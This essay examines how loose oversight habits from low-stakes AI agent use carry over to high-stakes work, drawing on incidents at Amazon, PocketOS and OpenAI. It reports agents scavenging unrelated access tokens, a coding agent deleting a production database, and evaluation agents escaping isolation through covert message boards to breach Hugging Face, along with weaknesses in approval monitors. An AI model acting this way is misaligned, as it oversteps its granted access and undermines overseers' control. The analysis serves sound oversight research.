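The participants also had a big advantage over most office workers because someone told them what was at stake. The students knew that the electrodes were disconnected, and the people judging hotel reviews knew what each error would cost. An approval prompt normally describes only the action, so the user has to work out how bad a mistake would be. The command to delete a test database may differ by one word from the command to delete the real one. A $200,000 invoice may be one line in a batch of forty.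 Stakes can also rise in small steps, as they did at the company that extended its calendar policy to room bookings and then to travel, so there is no obvious point at which to start checking more.

I expect carry-over to be weak when the difference in stakes is obvious and the person has time to think, and stronger when the high-stakes task looks like the low-stakes one. The behavior of Rafei and colleagues' forgetful participants is consistent with this, but my expectation is mostly a guess because no one has done the experiment that would settle it.

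### The missing experiment

That experiment would randomly assign people to start with low-stakes or high-stakes work, then give everyone high-stakes work containing a defect that triggers no warning. In the first stage, both groups should supervise the same agent for the same length of time, so that neither group knows it better.

Suppose that 50% of the people who started with high-stakes work would catch the defect, and only 35% of those who started with minor tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

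n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65] / (0.5 − 0.35)²,

or about 170. That makes 340 people in total, about a third as many as Anthropic hired to test its approval prompts. Smaller effects would be much more expensive to find. A fall from 50% to 45% would require over 1,500 people per group.

The first stage should last weeks rather than an hour because people form everyday habits slowly, but some participants would drop out over that time. Rafei and colleagues lost 12 of their first 42 volunteers to missed training sessions. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit about 240 people per group to finish with 170. They would also need to check that neither group lost more people than the other, since careless participants may be the most likely to quit.

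A useful second comparison would show half of each group a plain statement of the consequences of an error in the final stage and leave the other half to judge them from the task itself. If carry-over disappeared among people who saw the statement, companies could prevent much of it with a better prompt. Showing that the statement removes a 15-point drop would take about 340 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,400 in all.

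Finding no difference would also be informative. With 170 people per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so the researchers could rule out a large carry-over effect but not a fall from 50% to 45%. At a 2% error rate, that fall would still cost a company an average of $200 on each $200,000 payment.

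## How relaxed practice gets built into permissions, routines and staffing

A clerk may check an agent's work more carefully when it moves from managing calendars to making payments, but permission settings, shared logins, templates, daily review quotas and the number of reviewers stay the same until somebody changes them. If a company chose these when little was at stake, its checks on high-stakes work can be weak even though everyone involved is attentive, follows the policy and has a sensible opinion of the agent.

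### From a spare computer to the payments database

Suppose a company tries out an agent in March by having it tidy up old calendar data on a spare computer. The agent keeps writing short Python programs, and each one triggers an approval prompt.

1. The employee running the trial gets tired of clicking and adds a rule that allows every Python command. At worst, someone will have to spend an afternoon resetting the computer.
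2. The trial goes well, and a colleague copies the settings into a template for new users.
3. The IT department connects the agent to the company's systems through an existing shared login, because a new one would take a week to arrange. The login also opens the payments database, which nobody plans to use the agent for.
4. In September the finance team starts using the agent to prepare supplier payments and installs it from the template.
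5. The agent writes a Python program that overwrites a supplier's bank details. No approval prompt appears, because the rule from March covers it.

A Python program can delete files, change records or send data anywhere the login has access, so a rule that allows every Python command allows nearly everything. In finance, such a rule means the clerk never sees a request to check and so has no chance of catching such an error in time. With the error and catch rates used earlier, losing that check costs the company an average of $2,800 per $200,000 payment.

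Nobody decided to let the agent change payment records unsupervised, though an auditor might blame the finance team for not reading the template.

There is some evidence that real users take the first of these steps. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users set up blanket rules for convenience while approving actions by hand. When they switch to auto mode, in which another AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, Claude Code drops the rules it recognizes as letting the agent run any code, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the approving model. Narrow rules, such as one for running code formatters, stay in force.

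Anthropic doesn't report how many users had such rules or whether the rules led to any harm, and it warns that its list of dangerous rules is bound to be incomplete. The cleanup also runs only when the user changes modes, which software can easily detect. A user who moves from a spare computer to a payments database but keeps approving actions by hand hasn't changed modes, so the cleanup doesn't run.

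Agents can also carry access from one job to another on their own. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, instead of asking for permission, searched configuration files for other access tokens, which work much like passwords. A token issued for a different job would have given the agent access that nobody meant it to have. The problem is worse when a token allows more than its job requires, as happened at the software company PocketOS.

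Having an AI model approve actions doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic tested its approving model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Approval can therefore carry over from one action to another within a single session, even when no tired human is reviewing them.

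The March rule is a case of carry-over only if the finance team would have been stricter without the trial. They might have allowed every Python command anyway, to get rid of the prompts. But they would at least have seen a prompt and had to choose, whereas the template already allowed the commands.

Fixed arrangements can also help the company. Many finance departments require two people to release a large payment, and that requirement still applies when an agent prepares the paperwork. The March rule is most dangerous where the agent can change records directly, bypassing the department's procedure.

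### Rules that lose their reasons

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) use "routines" to mean an organization's rules, procedures, conventions and technologies, along with the beliefs that support them. They argue that organizations act more by matching procedures to situations than by calculating which choice would be best. Routines can outlast the people who started them and preserve "the lessons, but not the history".

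The template fits this description because it includes the rule about Python commands but doesn't record that its author was working on a spare computer. The finance team is also unlikely to work out whether the rule makes sense for payments, because the company already has a standard way to set up agents.

What one team learns about a problem may not reach another team, even within weeks. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, describes an evaluation at OpenAI during which agents gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Weeks before the breach, security staff had noticed agents using a shared software service as a message board, and had advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board, so they fixed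 only the fault they had found. The evaluation resumed, and the agents set up another board. The case shows how people can make a reasonable repair without knowing what their colleagues had already seen, though it didn't involve a move from low-stakes to high-stakes work.

A company can also get stuck with light checking because it has become good at it. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. An organization does well enough with an inferior procedure to keep using and improving it, so it never gets enough practice with a better one to make the better one worth using.

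Some arithmetic shows how this could happen with checking. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories, where the labor cost of the nth airframe was roughly

Cₙ = C₁ × n⁻ᵃ,

with a constant. Suppose that careful invoice checks follow the same curve, starting at $100 in staff time and getting 20% cheaper with each doubling of experience (a ≈ 0.32). The second check costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11. A quick glance, which staff have practiced on thousands of calendar entries, costs almost nothing.

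If a glance catches 10% of errors and a careful check catches 70%, the careful check saves an extra $72 on a $6,000 invoice (0.02 × 0.6 × $6,000). A manager who tries it once pays $100 to save $72 and goes back to glancing, even though the careful check would have been worth its cost by the fourth invoice.

With these numbers, the trap applies only at middling stakes. On a $200,000 payment, the careful check saves an extra $2,400, so nobody would reject it for costing $100. Levitt and March likewise expect an inferior routine to be less stable when the alternative is much better.

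They also describe superstitious learning, in which people feel sure they have learned what works but are wrong about the cause. This can happen in very good times, when only an exceptionally bad routine would fail. Minor tasks create similar conditions. If no calendar mistake can cost more than $50, light checking will look like a success, but so would almost any other amount of checking. A company could easily conclude that it has learned how to supervise agents.

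### Bad transfer in company acquisitions

The closest measurements of organizations misapplying old routines to new cases come from research on corporate acquisitions. Philip Morris, for example, successfully integrated the brewer Miller and then bought the soft-drink maker 7-Up in 1979, thinking the two businesses were reasonably similar. It reused the same strategies, lost $25 million and sold 7-Up within five years.

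*The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* (Haleblian and Finkelstein, 1999) analyzed 449 acquisitions and found that buyers did best with either very little acquisition experience or a lot of it. They also did better when a target resembled their earlier ones. Haleblian and Finkelstein infer that after a first acquisition, companies wrongly apply its lessons to dissimilar targets, and that with more experience they learn to tell similar targets from dissimilar ones.

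*Understanding Acquisition Performance* (Finkelstein and Haleblian, 2002) used data from 96 organizations and found that second acquisitions did worse than first ones, particularly when the two targets were in different industries. Companies whose first acquisition went badly are less likely to attempt a second, so some of the decline may reflect good luck the first time. But luck doesn't easily explain why the decline was larger when the targets were in different industries.

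In *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, Zollo (2005) studied 167 acquisitions by 29 American banks. The higher the proportion of a bank's earlier acquisitions that its managers rated successful, the worse its stock performed against similar companies over the three years after the next acquisition. The relationship was stronger at banks that had made more acquisitions. The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* (2009), reports the same pattern.

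Zollo attributes this to confidence growing faster than competence when results are hard to judge. Managers' ratings of their acquisitions had almost no correlation with later share performance (0.06). However, a bank's share price depends on much more than one acquisition. Managers also gave their ratings in retrospect, in a 1996 survey covering acquisitions back to 1985. If a recent merger had gone badly, earlier ones may have looked better by comparison, which would produce some of the same pattern without overconfidence.

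The harmful effect of past success was weaker at banks with more manuals, checklists and similar tools, and it disappeared at banks well above average in this respect. This is surprising if written rules are how bad habits spread. Zollo argues that writing a manual forces managers to work out why something succeeded or failed. Adding a rule to a settings file to stop a prompt from appearing doesn't require that kind of thought.

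The main reason to doubt all this is a much larger analysis. In *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, Langosch and Tumlinson combined 89 studies covering 83,132 acquisitions. They found a slightly positive average correlation of 0.03 between experience and performance, and no evidence that experience does harm on average. If experience often misled buyers, the correlation should be lowest in studies that covered many industries, but it averaged 0.04 in those studies and zero in studies of a single industry.

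This weakens the earlier conclusions but doesn't refute them. The average combines acquisitions that resembled a company's previous ones with acquisitions that didn't, and only the second group could suffer from bad transfer. Experience could help with the first group and hurt with the second, leaving an average close to zero.

Acquisitions, too, are only partly like agent deployments. In both, results can be hard to judge, and a new case can look like an old one but differ where it matters. But even a first acquisition is a high-stakes decision, and these studies measured financial results, not checking. The closest parallel to moving from low to high stakes is the difference between small and large acquisitions. Brueller and colleagues (2015) quote a claim from an earlier study that integrating small acquisitions typically requires very different processes from integrating large ones.

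Senior managers usually think about an acquisition for months, while a team may install an agent from a template in minutes. Organizations could therefore carry over unsuitable habits more often with agents than with acquisitions. But a bad setting takes minutes to change once someone notices it, while a bad merger can take years to undo.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

A company that corrects its settings still needs people who can check its agents' work. Some of the most direct measurements of whether professionals lose a skill when AI takes over part of it come from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The AI in these studies only highlights possible growths on the screen, so it isn't an agent.

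*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were by then using AI for other patients, so the drop looks like a habit spreading from assisted to unassisted work.

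However, Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and other things may have changed at the clinics. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right for a single study of this kind.

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in each phase.

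| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But a fairly large loss is still possible, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

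Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors' unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI elsewhere, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone. They suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors in the first study had got used to looking less hard for adenomas rather than forgotten how to find them. This would not do much to reassure a company that uses agents every day, because its staff would never get the break in which doctors seem to recover.

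Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But the study ran for three years, so doctors could have improved for other reasons, masking a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent.

### Too few people to check

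Reviewers can keep their skills and still lack the time to use them. Suppose a reviewer has to clear 400 calendar entries in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds for each. The company keeps the same quota when the agent moves to payments, but a careful check of a payment takes ten minutes. The reviewer may know how much is at stake, but could check at most 48 of the 400 payments properly. Checking them all would take more than eight people, and a company that let its reviewers go after a successful trial might need months to replace them.

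Many companies don't have separate reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person using an agent typically has to pursue their own goals while approving its actions and judging whether they are safe. A company can therefore cut review by giving users more work, and the cut wouldn't show up in headcount figures.

Cutting review is sometimes justified. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans either read twice, as is standard, or read with the help of AI. With AI, the reading workload fell by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers found between screenings, which would include those the radiologists had missed, were no more common. The researchers tested the reduced review on the high-stakes task itself and then tracked missed cancers.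 A company that cuts its payment reviewers because its calendar agent did well hasn't tested the cut on payments or checked what errors it would miss.

The evidence that companies make such cuts after early success with agents is mostly indirect. Some companies in the VentureBeat survey let certain agents act without human review, but the survey didn't cover whether they had reduced the number of reviewers. Layoffs at a company that is also pushing its staff to use AI, such as Amazon, don't show that reviewers lost their jobs or that success on minor tasks was the reason. More direct evidence would come from following companies from their first trials to serious uses, and recording how long a qualified person spent reviewing each item and why managers allowed that much time.

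Permissions should be easier to study than staffing, at least where a company keeps a history of its settings. The company could list every permission its payments agent has and count how many were granted before the agent began handling payments. To separate carry-over from general carelessness, it would also need to check agents that handled payments from the start. If those agents have equally broad permissions, starting with low-stakes work wasn't the problem.

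## What recent agent incidents show about carry-over

Few companies publish the history of their agents' permissions, but some of it comes out when an agent causes a public failure. Amazon, PocketOS and OpenAI all had such failures between December 2025 and July 2026, and each gave its own account of what went wrong. To see whether carry-over explains a failure, we can ask the same four questions each time:

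1. Did the organization have an earlier low-stakes practice?
2. Did the same people, tools or permissions reach the serious system?
3. Was the checking there weaker because of the earlier practice?
4. What else could explain the failure?

The damage an agent did usually shows what it could reach, but finding out why the checking was weak is much harder.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of a failure into three kinds. System factors are choices made in designing and developing the agent. Contextual factors are its circumstances, such as the tools it can use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how it understands information or makes decisions. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, its misjudgment of the invoice is a cognitive error, and its access to the bank account is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but it arises because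 of the other factors.

Carry-over would mostly happen through contextual factors, since these include any access people have left in place. An investigator who looks only at the agent's mistake will miss the carry-over. After finding that the agent had too much access, the investigator still has to learn who granted it, when and for what job.

### Amazon's December disruption

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. According to the Financial Times, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the outage affected one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

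Amazon had released Kiro in July and was pushing its engineers to use it. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo telling staff that the company didn't plan to support additional outside coding tools. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. A developer can meet a weekly target with a trivial task, so many engineers had probably used agents on minor work by December. But neither Amazon nor the newspaper describes what these particular engineers had used Kiro for, or how closely they had checked its output.

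The agent had access to a live system. Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Changes to the system would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers could make them without it. One senior employee called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Here, the practice of giving broad access carried over from people to agents, rather than from minor work to serious work. Broad access may be reasonable for an engineer who knows that deleting a live system is a bad way to repair it, but it is riskier to give it to an agent that may not know this.

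Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro asks for authorization by default. Amazon added in a blog post that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work.

This is a defense of Kiro, but it isn't evidence against carry-over, which is a claim about how people supervise agents. The incident would be a good example of carry-over if someone had granted the engineer those permissions for a small job and never removed them, but not if someone had made a mistake in the settings the week before. Amazon's reply is consistent with both explanations.

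The loss was also small. Amazon says no customers asked about the interruption, so it was arguably closer to a near miss, in which an agent deleted a live system that happened not to matter much. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review is a sensible way to catch user errors, so I'm not persuaded by The Decoder's view that these safeguards cast doubt on the claim of simple user error. If anything, Amazon's response is evidence against the worry that harmless accidents only reassure people.

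### The retail outages of March 2026

The stakes were high in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours and customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this was one of four high-severity incidents that week.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. One contributing factor the note listed was "novel GenAI usage" for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". This would fit a company that had moved AI into important work before working out how to check it there, whether or not the company had used AI for minor work first.

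Amazon disputes most of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the engineer's mistake do more damage than it should have. Amazon concludes that the cause was unrelated to AI.

An engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice that nobody has updated it for years, while an AI tool's answer based on that page may give no hint of the page's age. The engineer at Amazon might still have made the same mistake after reading the page directly. If the engineer trusted the tool because it had been right about smaller things, then trust carried over, but Amazon has published nothing that shows whether this happened.

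Amazon's job cuts are another possible explanation. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units dealing with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, reviewers may have been too busy to check changes properly, regardless of how the company first used AI.

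The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who called the meeting, was introducing a rule that junior and mid-level engineers must get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It would have been a poor remedy for carry-over anyway, because the stakes depend on what a change affects, not on who made it or with what tool. A junior engineer would need approval for a trivial AI-assisted fix, while a senior engineer could use an agent to change the checkout page without approval.

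Another reported measure did target higher-stakes systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect Amazon's shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before it went live.

For those 90 days, Amazon came closer than any other organization in these cases to combining wide low-stakes use of agents with strict high-stakes practice. According to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, it later gave staff access to more coding agents, and a spokesperson said 83% of its engineers were using Kiro. A company can therefore use agents heavily in everyday work and still set a much stricter standard where more is at risk.

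This is only modest evidence against carry-over. Amazon imposed the reset after the outages, which fits the worry that companies that start small won't be strict until something has gone wrong. A rule requiring two reviews also doesn't show that either reviewer reads the change carefully. And 90 days isn't long, given that NASA's reforms after *Challenger* lasted years before they broke down.

### A staging task at PocketOS

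PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before they go live. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data of PocketOS's customers.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how this happened:

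1. Crane created an access token for adding and removing web domains, and the company kept it in a file.
2. The same token could also delete databases at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane says that nobody at PocketOS knew this.
3. In the staging environment, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.
4. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found the one for domains, in a file unrelated to its task.
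5. Railway carried out the deletion at once, without asking anyone to confirm it.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That guess was the cognitive error, and the token was the contextual factor that made the error so damaging.

The PocketOS incident is the clearest of these cases because we can see both the minor job and the permission that connected it to the live database. Keeping a token in an ordinary file is reasonable if the worst anyone can do with it is break a web address. But this token also gave access to the live database, so PocketOS was protecting that database no better than its web addresses. Without the domain work, the token wouldn't have been there for the agent to find, so in this sense the low-stakes use did weaken the company's protection.

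PocketOS misjudged the stakes of the token. That is different from the mistake people worry about when a company starts small, which is checking high-stakes work too lightly out of habit. PocketOS never moved the agent to the production database. The agent got there on its own while everyone thought it was doing minor work, and Crane's account doesn't suggest that anyone had come to trust it with live data.

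Crane complains that Railway required no confirmation, but he doesn't say whether Cursor, the coding tool that ran the agent, showed an approval prompt before the command ran. If someone had turned on auto-approve after months of uneventful staging work, PocketOS would be a much better example of carry-over. If Cursor had failed to show a prompt when it should have, the failure would be a product defect. The agent's written "confession", which Crane quotes at length, doesn't settle this, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

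Crane had claimed that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that it did, but concedes that the easiest way through the setup gave users more access than their work required. Either way, someone setting up a small job was likely to end up with broad access.

Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used a different route, which Railway had long offered for automated scripts and which had no such delay. As at Amazon, an arrangement that had worked for people and their scripts was less safe once agents could use it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and says it recovered all of PocketOS's data.

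PocketOS's serious failure during routine work isn't unusual. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and concluded that the most consequential ones came during ordinary tasks, not from deliberate misuse. Coding agents mostly do ordinary tasks, so we would expect most of their failures to happen there. Even so, a company can't assume that a task is low-stakes just because the request is routine.

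### OpenAI's signals before the Hugging Face breach

An OpenAI test of the models' hacking skills led to the Hugging Face breach, and staff had noticed that something was wrong weeks before the breach. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert.

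| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board | Work continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The agents' activity had put a shared internal service out of action | OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed evaluations |
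| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping evaluation runs and investigated |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, two weeks after the June alert. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't find out until a week after the breach. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. The agents had run code on 41 of its live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

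In some ways, OpenAI clearly had not treated testing as low-stakes. It ran the tests on isolated computers, which would have been pointless if it had thought the models harmless. It also had a good reason to use fewer safeguards than in its products, because the tests had to measure what the models could do, and a model that refuses every dangerous task looks less capable than it is.

That reason doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, though. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It already ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. A monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have made the models look less capable, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. So OpenAI was watching its everyday coding agents more closely than agents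 that were practicing breaking into software.

This makes most sense if OpenAI assumed that nothing could get off the isolated computers. As long as that was true, a misbehaving agent could do little harm, and light monitoring was reasonable. But the sighting in late May showed that the assumption was false. By then at the latest, the tests were high-stakes, but the monitoring did not change.

This resembles carry-over, since the agents and infrastructure were largely the same and the level of checking had once seemed adequate. If OpenAI had designed the evaluation from scratch in June, knowing that agents could reach the internet, it would probably have watched them more closely. But it might have done so because it knew about the danger, not because it was free of old habits. To show that habit was the problem, we would need to know that the people deciding how to monitor the tests understood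 the danger and still didn't change the monitoring.

OpenAI's account suggests that many people there didn't understand what was happening, since the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board. This differs from normalization of deviance at NASA, where people knew about the damage and accepted it. The June decision not to stop the evaluation is closer to the NASA pattern, but the on-call staff may not have known about the May sighting either.

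The models' training is also part of the explanation. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. That would have made the tests more dangerous no matter how carefully the staff had worked before.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts, so responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

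### "Good enough" at the Department of Transportation

Someone in charge can also lower standards on purpose. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and that they wanted "good enough."

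Gemini would only write drafts, so it wouldn't be an agent, but the department would still have to decide how carefully to check them. Federal agencies had already used AI for years for low-stakes work such as translating documents and sorting public comments. By the time of the report, according to one employee, the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule that it hadn't yet published.

This sequence resembles carry-over, but little evidence connects the use of AI for translations to its use for drafting rules. The plan's supporters wanted speed, and ProPublica doesn't report that any of them pointed to AI's record on translations. Zerzan wanted complete drafts ready within 30 days for review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which vets federal rules. He thought Gemini could produce a first version in 20 minutes. Leaders who want more rules faster might accept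 lower quality even if nobody in government had used AI before.

Zerzan was talking about rules when he said "good enough." One could defend that standard for first drafts, since staff and outside reviewers would still go over them, but the department's plans for checking the drafts don't sound thorough. At a demonstration in December, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee came away thinking that their job would be to proofread. Proofreading catches a wrong date, but not a conflict with a statute or a missing hazard. Finding those errors takes much of the same expertise as writing the rule. The department had also lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in about a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

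The presenter also reportedly called most of the text in these documents' preambles "word salad". Agencies use the preamble to explain their reasons for a rule, and the law requires federal rules to rest on reasoned decisions. If staff come to treat preambles as filler that nobody needs to check, they will have misjudged the stakes, much as PocketOS did with its token.

A standard that is lowered openly is at least easier to oppose than one that declines unnoticed. Staff at the department knew what their leaders were proposing, and some objected through the press.

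### What incident records leave out

These cases became public, and they aren't typical. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope.

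Small differences at each filter compound. Suppose a dramatic failure, such as a deleted database, has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters, and a quiet failure, such as an overpaid invoice, has a 50% chance. About 26% of dramatic failures would reach the incident database (0.8⁶), but only 1.6% of quiet ones would (0.5⁶). If the two kinds were equally common, the incident database would hold about 17 dramatic failures for every quiet one. A person who has stopped reading payment requests is more likely to cause a quiet failure, so incident records may well understate carry-over.

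Incident reports leave out evidence against carry-over. If a company checks its agent's calendar work loosely and its payments strictly, and loses nothing, nobody has a reason to file a report. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, depends on media reports, which favor surprising or controversial events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. To learn how often careful checking works, researchers would need records of errors that people caught in time. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting these records directly from the organizations that use AI.

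Better databases would help with some of this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, usefully separates cases in which someone was harmed from demonstrations that harm was possible. To study carry-over, researchers would also need to know how each organization had used and checked its agent before the failure.

Even basic facts about an incident can be uncertain. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", while the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry records that Railway helped recover data. The summary was probably fair on the day of the OECD entry, when PocketOS was still working from a three-month-old backup.

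Most accounts of what caused these incidents come from people with something to gain. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame an engineer rather than the tool. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, can't recall AWS ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage, but Amazon published two such demands in three weeks once AI was part of the story. Its statements are also hard to reconcile. When the Financial Times asked about two AWS disruptions, Amazon said that "in both instances" the cause was user error, but it later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Critics aren't neutral either. Employees who fear for their jobs may be quick to blame AI, and Crane would rather blame Cursor and Railway than his own company's handling of a token.

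OpenAI's wording varies in a similar way. According to The Next Web, its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have", which is an admission of fault.

The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose that 90 out of 100 companies start their agents on low-stakes tasks, as official guidance recommends, and the other 10 go straight to high-stakes work. If a tenth of each group later has a serious failure, nine of the ten failures will come from companies that started with low-stakes tasks, even though starting that way made no difference. Most incidents would therefore follow earlier low-stakes use even if no habits carried over.

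A proper study would compare failure rates. Suppose it found that companies that started small failed twice as often. They might also have been less experienced with software, and that could be the real cause. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* describes a measure called the E-value, which shows how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain such a result entirely. If RR is the ratio of the two failure rates, then

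E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 2, E is about 3.4. Inexperience would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among companies that started small, and it would have to make failure at least 3.4 times as likely. Those are large effects for one hidden factor, so a doubled failure rate would be hard to explain away. If the failure rate were only 20% higher, E would be about 1.7, and a fairly ordinary difference between the companies could explain it. Nobody can calculate either ratio from an incident database, because it doesn't include the companies that had no incidents.

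## How risk tiers sort uses, and where the sorting fails

A company has to decide how closely to check its agents without waiting for better incident data. Regulators and engineers often handle such decisions with risk tiers, which group uses by possible harm and set required safeguards for each group. Someone describes a use, such as "the agent prepares supplier payments", judges how much harm it could do, and assigns it to a tier on that basis.

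With tiers, people don't have to apply the checking rule separately to every action. For example, a company might leave everything that could cost less than $357 unchecked and require a second reader for anything above $10,000. This should prevent carry-over, because the clerk has to check payments no matter what was normal for calendar entries. But it works only if people put each use in the right tier and do what that tier requires.

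### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. IMY, Sweden's privacy authority, lists the Act's four classes as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk.

- **Unacceptable:** The Act bans these uses, such as social scoring. In July 2026 the EU added AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent.
- **High:** Providers must manage risks, document the system, build in automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Organizations that use the system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.
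- **Limited:** Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a machine or looking at certain AI-generated content.
- **Minimal:** The Act imposes almost no specific duties.

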